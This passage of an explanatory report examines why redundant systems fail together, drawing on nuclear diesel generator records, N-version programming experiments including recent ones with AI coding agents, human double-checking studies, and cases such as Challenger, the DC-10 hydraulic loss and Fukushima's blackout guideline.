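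The choice of prior also noticeably affects the estimates. Ma and colleagues report that priors based on generators alone have means 40% to 70% lower than that of the general prior. This suggests that the general prior has made diesel generators look somewhat more prone to joint failure than they are. Ma and colleagues also report that the NRC plans to use priors specific to each type of component in its next update.

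Analysts must also decide how far back to look. US estimates published in 2003 used data from 1985 onwards. Later updates moved the starting year to 1991, then 1997, and most recently 2006, leaving out earlier periods with many more events. Partly as a result, the prior for a group of two halved, from 0.041 to 0.0205. Using recent data makes sense because the number of common-cause events across all US components fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. But a cause that occurs once in 50 years will probably be missing from a 15-year record. Ma and colleagues warn that the shortage of events is making the parameters harder to estimate and may require a new method.

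Idaho National Laboratory's *Emergency Diesel Generator Insights 2002 Update* (2003) noted that it would take many years without a complete failure of diesels to show a statistically significant decline in such failures. Most of the complete failures since 1985 had been in instruments and controls, but each had involved a different part, so fixing the part that failed last time would not have prevented the next failure.

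An average also hides large differences between causes. For pumps failing to start, Ma and colleagues put the two-pump alpha factor at 0.011 overall but 0.035 when the cause is environmental. The highest values in Ma and Kvarfordt's tables are for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme environmental conditions, which are rare in ordinary operation, block one of a pair, the estimated chance that they block both is 15%, about 18 times the figure for diesels failing to start.

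### Fires, floods and the three accidents

These parameters could not have predicted the three accidents. The Browns Ferry fire predates the US database, and nuclear records contain nothing about ice crystals in an airliner's speed probes. Fukushima Daiichi is a fairer test of them, because analysts had studied its kind of diesels for decades.

One problem is defining a diesel failure. NEA's definition includes the engine and generator but excludes the external cooling water supply, which analysts normally model separately. Unit 6's two water-cooled generators most likely stopped for lack of seawater, so under this definition their loss would count as a cooling water failure and would not raise the diesel parameters.

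The US database collects events reactor by reactor, while the Fukushima tsunami hit six reactors at once. In NEA's data, 50 of the 224 diesel generator events affected more than one reactor. Idaho National Laboratory is now planning a limited study of joint failures across reactors on the same site. Some analysts expect the links between reactors to be weaker in most cases than the links within one, so applying the existing parameters to a whole site could overstate the risk. The links may be weaker when the cause is a faulty maintenance procedure, but they were not weaker in the tsunami.

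The records also come mostly from ordinary conditions. Plants discovered only eight of the 224 events when they needed their diesels, compared with 66 in maintenance or testing and 53 in tests during operation. NEA concludes that periodic tests may be good at finding diesel faults, but a test in a dry room cannot show how the diesels would perform if the room flooded.

Analysts reasonably reply that nobody should use a beta or alpha factor to predict a large fire or flood. They model such hazards separately. For a flood, they estimate how often one of a given height will occur, work out which rooms it will reach, and treat the vulnerable equipment there as failed. Beta and alpha factors are for the many smaller causes that nobody has modelled individually. Ma and Kvarfordt therefore leave out events that the plant models already represent explicitly, which avoids counting the same risk twice.

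The reply holds only if somebody builds the separate model. The Reactor Safety Study calculated the risk from cable fires only after Browns Ferry, and TEPCO's risk calculations for its older units left out tsunamis. Leaving a hazard out of both the general parameters and the separate models effectively assigns it a probability of zero.

A separate model also requires a good estimate of how often the hazard occurs. TEPCO's trial estimate of the frequency of tsunamis above 10 metres was so low that even a model in which the flood destroyed all the basement equipment would have given a very small risk. But the model would also have shown that one flood threatened nearly all the backup power.

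Even weak parameter estimates are better than simply multiplying the individual failure probabilities, which amounts to setting beta at zero. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, calls modelling them "still a critical issue" but says that analysts must quantify them to avoid grossly underestimating risk. For two diesels failing to start, using even the rough US figures corrects an error of about a factor of five. The figures also give engineers a reason to look for shared causes before buying another generator.

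## Experiments on whether separate programs and people fail independently

Plant records show how often diesel generators have failed together, but those generators shared designs, sites and maintenance crews. In an experiment, researchers can keep the backups separate from the start, and they have done this most thoroughly with computer programs.

Programs do not wear out, so their failures come from design faults, and a second copy of a program has all the faults of the first. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the program without contacting each other, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority result. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

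### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program. The program was a small part of an imaginary missile defence system. It read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

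The students could consult textbooks but not one another. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for every program, because testing them all on the same set might have removed the same faults from each. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

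Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

Given these individual rates, independent programs would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The statistical test compares the excess with the variation that chance would produce:

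$$z = \frac{1255 - 126}{\sqrt{126}} \approx 100$$

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

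Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but not always with the limited precision that the students had to use. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with the same fault can therefore fail mostly on different inputs. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs also sometimes made both fail on the same input.

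Shared teaching is unlikely to explain the common faults, since each involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch one person's slips more easily than widespread misunderstandings. If so, testing improves each program, but a larger share of its remaining faults also appear in the others.

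### The dispute with UCLA

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rejected the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quote the group's objections and answer each one.

The critics blamed the faults on a casual programming process and too little testing, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only checked whether a program could enter the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing. The students' programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average failure rate was 27%, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard.

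A later UCLA project had produced six programs in six languages, and the critics stressed that very few of the programs' faults were identical. But the project's published results included no failure rates and no test of independence, and counting identical faults is a poor substitute for measuring coincident failures. The critics also thought the missile problem was too small, because its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the 64-page document was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less room to differ.

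The objection about voting matters more in some systems than in others. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, neither wrong answer gets a majority, and the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system still produces no correct answer. They were right for a flight control system with no safe way to stop. A railway can handle the same disagreement more easily, by stopping trains. A Swedish system that ran two programs turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

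The strongest reply to the critics was a repeat of the experiment. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the UCLA critics, had 20 programs written at four universities using a method closely related to UCLA's. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics' conjecture that a better process would produce independent failures remained untested, and they had no failure data to support it.

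### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically that programs written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together if some inputs are harder than others, even when the programmers had no teacher in common.

Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ × θ, just as independence implies. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs:

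$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual estimate, which assumes that failures are independent. Because the variance is never negative, the probability of joint failure is at least as high as that estimate, and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and half of all programmers get them wrong, while on the rest only one programmer in 10,000 does.

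| Inputs | Share of inputs | One version fails (θ) | Both fail (θ²) | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

A single version fails on about 0.51% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on the same input 0.0026% of the time, but the true chance is 0.25%, nearly 100 times higher. Once one version has failed, the other has a 49% chance of failing on the same input, because that input is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

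Majority voting would barely help here. On a hard input, two or more of the three versions fail together half the time, as often as a single version fails, so the overall failure rate drops only from 0.51% to 0.50%. If more than half of programmers got the hard inputs wrong, adding versions would make a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. Two programs that can each shut down a plant do better, because protection is lost only if both fail.

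Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder hypothetical case, in which no input caused more than 10% of programmers' versions to fail and a single version failed on about one input in 5,000. Under their model, it took 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if versions failed independently.

The model describes averages over all the programs that people might write, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. A project cannot easily measure θ for its own inputs, because that would take many separate versions of the same program. The idea also applies outside software. Ice crystals at high altitude were a hard input for the speed probes on Air France 447, and when one probe iced up, that was strong evidence that the others soon would.

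### Forcing the programs to differ

If people find the same inputs hard because they work in similar ways, a project can make them work differently. It might require different programming languages, algorithms or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this kind of forced diversity. Each method, A or B, now has its own θ for each input:

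$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In theory, two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. If each method has trouble with 1% of inputs, as before, but a different 1%, both programs fail on about one input in a million, compared with 26 in a million under independence.

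That advantage shrinks quickly if the hard inputs overlap. If half the inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B, joint failures rise to about 1,250 in a million. This is half the rate for two programs written by the same method, but almost 50 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in the data from the 27 programs. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they describe that experiment as rather contrived. They also point out that a second method may differ usefully from the first but produce much worse programs, making a pair with one program from each method less reliable than two programs written by the better method.

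### What diversity still gained

Extra versions can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average majority of three failed on about 40, making the system roughly 18 times more reliable. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, would have predicted about one failure in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

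Results varied widely around these averages. One program produced half of all the individual failures, so part of the benefit came from outvoting it. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, and no vote could improve on the six programs that never failed. But a real project would struggle to know which of its programs was the good one.

Littlewood and colleagues report that in an experiment with industrial programmers, a system with one main program and one alternative masked about 70% of the main program's failures. In every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. None of the experiments showed whether spending the same money on testing one program would have improved reliability more.

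Even identical programs do not always fail together. Tandem computers ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines and tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software. Many faults appear only when a computer is in a particular internal state, and the two machines were not in exactly the same state. The difference in state gives no protection against a fault that depends only on the input.

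### Programs written by AI

The cost of writing extra versions had limited the method to a few specialised uses, but AI has removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. They used the original missile specification, five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations tried, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests.

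The new programs were somewhat more reliable than the students', and 27 of them had no failures in a million tests. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent system often made no difference. More than half of the pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is determined by the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. With a limit of 8, a program using the wrong circle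 would wrongly report that the points did not fit.

Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Some smaller disagreements about angles fit that description, but the circle error is a mistake in geometry. A specification that spelled out the method might have prevented it, but every program would then have used the same method.

They then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three. The table compares their results with earlier figures that Knight and Leveson collected.

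| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, majority of three | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 1983 | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% | Not tested |
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% | Rejected |
| NASA, 1989 | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% | Rejected |
| Ron and colleagues, 2026 | 48 | 1,000,000 | 0.039% | 0.013% | Rejected |

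Voting made the AI-written programs about three times more reliable on average, a much smaller gain than in 1986. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. About a third of the groups still failed, and nearly all of their failures appear to come from one block of 419 inputs that many programs got wrong.

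In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test than one specification with one program from each combination. They used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then counted a program, or the majority output of several programs, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every remaining test.

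The average program met that standard 88% of the time. Majority voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and among five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs delivered only 43% of the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five delivered 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to about a quarter. Mixing languages helped a little, but asking for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference.

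The best choice of models did better. One pair with unusually different failures achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions. But no combination beat the strongest single model, which was right 98% of the time. When weaker programs outvote a strong one, the result can be worse.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall features of a grid, such as its size, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. A tester who saw only the different patterns might have thought the programs had little in common. The study did not test the largest models available, so the percentages may not hold for stronger ones. Contest problems are also unusually precise, and real specifications leave more room for a shared misunderstanding.

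### A second pair of eyes

Littlewood and colleagues trace the idea of redundant computing to Charles Babbage, who advocated using two computers when the word still meant a person who did calculations. Unlike programs, two people may each know that the other is there and work less carefully as a result, which psychologists call social loafing.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. An automated aid sometimes failed to point out a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Crews missed the unannounced problems and followed the wrong instructions as often as individuals did. If one person misses 40% of problems, two independent observers should miss only 16%, so the lack of any benefit is striking. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but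 not how often they missed problems. The participants were students, and both members of a crew relied on the same aid, so reduced effort is only one possible explanation.

Cymek (2018) found in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* that people who monitored an automated process with a partner checked it less than people who monitored it alone.

A later experiment separated the effect of having a partner from the difficulty of the cases. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, missing 16%, while people working after the robot found 3.3 of the same five, missing 34%. Both groups spent a similar amount of time and looked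 at almost the whole board, so the second group may have looked without paying full attention.

Double checks can still work. In a randomised trial that Douglass and colleagues published in 2018, pairs of nurses prepared medicines in a simulated emergency that contained two planted errors. With a single check, 54% noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, compared with 100% with a double check. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The double-checking pairs did at least as well as expected from two independent checks, which would catch about 79% of the vial errors and 17% of the dosing errors. But the trial had only 43 pairs, and the difference for the dosing error could have been due to chance.

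Evidence from ordinary hospital practice looks less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children. When the rules required a double check, the error rate was not clearly lower for doses that received one than for doses that did not. The second nurse almost never checked independently, and the first nurse usually told them what the answer should be. When double checks were optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, but the comparison was not randomised, and the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in other ways.

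### From students and simulators to real systems

Experiments with student programmers can test the claim that separate work guarantees independent failures, because one clear exception disproves it. They are much less useful for predicting how often two professional flight control programs will fail together. In the 1986 experiment, even a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience shared failures with a student who had none. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but their common training could make the remaining ones more alike.

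The experiments also leave out parts of real projects. The missile programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and earlier users had already corrected the specification. In a large system, many faults arise where components meet or because the requirements are wrong, and then every team may build in the same error. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software on the A320 and its successors. By 2001, no software design fault was reported to have caused a catastrophic failure in systems of this kind, but Littlewood and colleagues considered this only weak evidence that diversity was the reason.

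Laboratory studies of people have a similar limitation. Volunteers spend about an hour on an unfamiliar task in which nobody can get hurt, and problems occur far more often than in a real control room. These studies can show that having a second checker sometimes changes the first one's behaviour, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in a cockpit or a hospital.

Testing the real system would avoid these problems, but it is impractical when the system must be very reliable. To be 99% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure. If they test two such systems separately and assume that the systems fail independently, they need only about 9,200 tests to claim that both will fail together no more than once in a million demands. Checking that claim directly would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli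 conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

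## Why redundancy raised confidence

An organisation that tests two safety systems separately and multiplies the results saves a great deal of work and can show regulators and the public a far smaller failure probability. Researchers in sociology and political science have asked whether backups lead people to trust a system more than they should.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a theory of redundancy in 1956, when engineers were trying to build dependable computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result, which could make the system more reliable than its components. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) calls this a breakthrough because engineers were reaching the limit of what they could gain by improving each part.

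In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government, where reformers tended to regard overlap between public agencies as waste. He argued that an administration with no duplication can fail wherever one of its parts fails, while overlapping agencies can make up for each other's errors. This is a good reason to want backups, although two agencies that rely on the same report may both be wrong.

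### A billion hours without a failure

Downer's main argument is about certification. US regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of more than a billion flight hours between failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

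Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system runs for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing, an observer who began with no opinion should give only even odds that it will last another billion hours. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years even with 1,000 copies running at once.

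Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to support the one-in-a-billion claim, an approach Downer (2017) calls "test and multiply" in *The Aviation Paradox*. Suppose the channels fail independently and the aircraft loses a function only if all of them fail within the same hour. The table shows how much testing each channel would then need.

| Channels | Failure rate each must meet, per hour | Testing without a failure, at 95% confidence | Time with one copy on test |
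|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3,000,000,000 hours | 342,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 31,600 | 95,000 hours | 11 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours | 4 months |

Using three channels reduces the testing required from hundreds of thousands of years to a few months. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently, which the tests do not check. If 1% of each channel's failures also disabled the other two, the system would fail about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as claimed.

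Even a longer test might not reveal that redundant programs don't fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two or more would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in well-isolated hardware, but not for design errors.

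In Downer's account, regulators had reason to accept the shortcut because the public and politicians wanted a number that no manufacturer could have produced from tests alone. He adds that the demand for numerical proof almost forces designers to use redundancy, even where another design might be safer.

The calculation also leaves out judgements that are hard to express as numbers. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, US and European regulators had identically worded rules on segregating redundant wiring. The Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process. Regulators also assess pilots separately from the aircraft, so a pilot's mistake in choosing which of two systems to trust does not count against the aircraft's reliability. Airbus similarly relied on crews when it classified the speed-probe incidents before flight 447.

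Confidence in airliners has nevertheless proved largely justified. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and investigating failures thoroughly, which lets regulators judge a new airliner by the record of similar ones. Concorde, which differed much more from earlier designs, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far higher rate than that of conventional airliners.

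Reactors have no comparable record. There were only about 400 in 2011, of many designs, and Downer argues that nuclear regulators therefore actually depend on the calculations. He cites estimates of one serious accident every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a higher rate than official assessments predicted.

Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) extends the argument to other technologies that society cannot allow to fail, such as deep-sea drilling platforms. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains the book's title. A rational accident results from a belief that engineers had good reason to hold but that was wrong in a way their tests and models had missed. The description only partly fits flight 447 and Fukushima, because earlier incidents had given clear warnings of both.

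### Extra parts and extra ways to fail

*Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of sociologist Charles Perrow's study of the Three Mile Island accident, makes a different case against relying on backups. Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it. Redundancy can make this worse by adding parts and connections. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant flow, causing some of the fuel to melt.

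Backups also need equipment to detect a failure and switch over, and not all of that equipment can have its own backup. A 1993 report for the US aviation regulator, which Downer quotes, acknowledged that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Safety devices and backups can also give false signals. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that such signals in the US missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear wars.

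Downer gives an imaginary example in which extra engines make an aircraft more dangerous. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on one engine. With $n$ engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

$$1 - (0.99^n - 0.09^n)$$

where $0.99^n$ is the chance that no engine explodes and $0.09^n$ is the chance that they all fail without exploding.

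| Engines | All fail | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The second engine greatly reduces the danger, but the third and fourth increase it. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four. Someone who looked only at the first column of percentages would think each added engine made the aircraft ten times safer.

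The example depends on its numbers. If only one failure in 1,000 were an explosion, three engines would be safer than two. Perrow himself wrote that two engines are better than one and four better than two. His critics also object that he treats redundancy as almost the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also simplify a design or remove the hazard. His theory better explains why backups can disappoint than why people expect too much of them. People may do so partly because they can easily calculate a backup's benefit but struggle even to list the new interactions it creates.

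### Guards who rely on one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear plants. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a plant less secure in three ways.

The first is common-mode error, his term for a single problem that defeats the whole system. A guard, for example, could help thieves or terrorists. If each guard had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of 10 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 would have nearly a 10% chance. Like an exploding engine, a traitor can do harm that the others may be unable to prevent.

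Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, or social loafing among the guards. Guards would have to slack off a lot to cancel out the benefit of adding a second one. Suppose a guard working alone misses 10% of intruders. Two equally careful and independent guards would miss 1%. They would do worse than the single guard only if each missed more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. In the circuit-board experiment, people who inspected after a robot missed about twice as many defects as people working alone. A drop in effort that large would make a second inspector much less useful, but two inspectors would usually still miss fewer defects than one.

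The third mechanism, overcompensation, means taking more risk because a backup exists. A plant manager with twice as many guards might agree to store dangerous material in a more exposed place. Perrow similarly suggested that people get used to a certain level of risk and respond to a safety improvement by being less careful elsewhere. Overcompensation is hard to establish from individual accidents. When an Airbus A320 flew into trees at an air show at Habsheim in France in 1988, one commentator blamed the pilot's faith that the computers would keep the aircraft safe. The pilot denied this and blamed a faulty altimeter.

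Theoretical work shows that these effects are possible. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a model in which free-riding makes a more redundant system less reliable. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, and neither result shows how much real guards reduce their effort. Sagan accepts that his arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, not proof that adding guards is a mistake.

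### Failures that crews were not trained for

The clearest sign that people trust a backup too much may be that they stop preparing for its failure. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. According to Downer, the industry considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

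The aircraft had flown through volcanic ash, which clogged its engines. They restarted after it glided down out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. The industry had trusted its backups, but it had also underestimated a hazard, since nobody had considered volcanic ash. Even without knowing about ash, engineers could have seen that all four engines shared the same air. Having four engines seems to have made it less urgent to ask what might be in that air.

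In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and their power sources had different designs. The aviation community had thought it obvious that all three could not fail, and crews had not been trained for it. The pilots kept some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and saved many of the people on board. Downer's evidence for the earlier belief is a talk given in 1991. A document from before the accident would be stronger evidence, because speakers who know about the accident may make the old view sound more confident than it was.

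### The secondary O-ring on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had a rubber seal called an O-ring, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup.

Drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 history of the launch decision, Downer writes that NASA had long known the O-rings were a problem but trusted the joint because each ring was paired with a second and no failure had ever breached both. He suggests that overconfidence caused by redundancy may partly explain the decision to launch.

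The formal record complicates this explanation. NASA classed the joint as redundant in 1980, but in December 1982, more than three years before the accident, it withdrew that classification and listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. Tests had shown that the pressure of the burning fuel bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill, so the secondary ring might not seal if the primary failed.

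Even so, people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, kept citing the secondary ring as a reason to fly. The joint took a fraction of a second to bend, and engineers expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary failed before then. A flight in April 1985 seemed to support them. Engineers later found that gas had burned past the primary ring in a joint at one booster's nozzle, but the secondary ring had held. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight.

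On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against flying, because cold rubber is stiffer and the primary ring would take longer to seal. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. In their written recommendation, Thiokol's managers accepted that the cold would slow the primary ring, but argued that the secondary ring was already in position and would seal if the primary did not. Both rings were made of the same rubber and were equally cold, so the cold that made the primary ring more likely to need a backup also made the secondary ring less reliable.

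The recommendation is direct evidence that managers used a backup to justify the launch. It is less clear that their belief in the backup caused the decision. NASA was trying to keep to a demanding schedule, and Thiokol's managers changed their position after NASA, their customer, objected. The managers may have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. The waivers suggest that the secondary ring did influence NASA's decisions, because NASA kept flying for months before the argument about the cold.

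The shuttle's record of 24 flights without a disaster also gave less reason for confidence than it seemed to. Using a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to a run of successes, an observer who started with no opinion would still have put the chance of disaster on the next flight at about 1 in 26.

### Japan's 1990 blackout guideline

In August 1990, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, issued a guide for reviewing nuclear plant designs. The guide required plants to withstand only a short loss of all AC power, in practice about 30 minutes. The commission explained that designers did not need to consider a long blackout because they could expect workers to repair the transmission lines or the emergency power system. It added that designers did not have to assume a total loss of AC power if the emergency system was reliable enough.

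This is stronger evidence than a recollection after an accident, because the commission wrote it more than 20 years before the tsunami and gave the backup supply as a reason to leave something out of the design. It argued that a plant had two sources of power and that restoring either one would end the blackout. That works if workers can still repair the grid or the generators after whatever disabled both. At Fukushima Daiichi, restoring the grid would not have been enough because the switchgear had flooded.

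Redundancy did not always lead regulators to this conclusion, however. US plants also had several power lines and diesel generators, but in 1988 the NRC adopted a rule requiring them to cope with a loss of all AC power for a set time, typically four or eight hours. The difference suggests that other factors also influenced Japan's regulators, such as the good record of the Japanese grid and the cost of changing existing plants. The American rule would not have been enough at Fukushima, because the blackout there lasted for days and several units also lost their batteries.

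### When backups worked

Other researchers took a more favourable view of redundancy after studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In 1987, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described redundancy as a key strategy in flight operations on US aircraft carriers, and criticised managers who would remove it to improve efficiency. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams on navy ships, found that members shared knowledge and had light enough workloads to monitor and help one another. A second person with the time and knowledge to notice a mistake is a better backup than one who only signs the same form.

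These studies show that people can stay cautious even when they have backups. The studies cannot show that redundancy caused the good records, because the researchers chose organisations that were already performing well. Less successful organisations may have had just as many backups.

Operating records provide more systematic evidence for redundancy. In the US diesel records, nearly all failures to start were independent, and in most of those cases another diesel could presumably have taken over. People can also be useful backups. Apollo's engineers described the astronaut as a redundant component, and the crew of Apollo 13 improvised repairs that no automatic system could have made.

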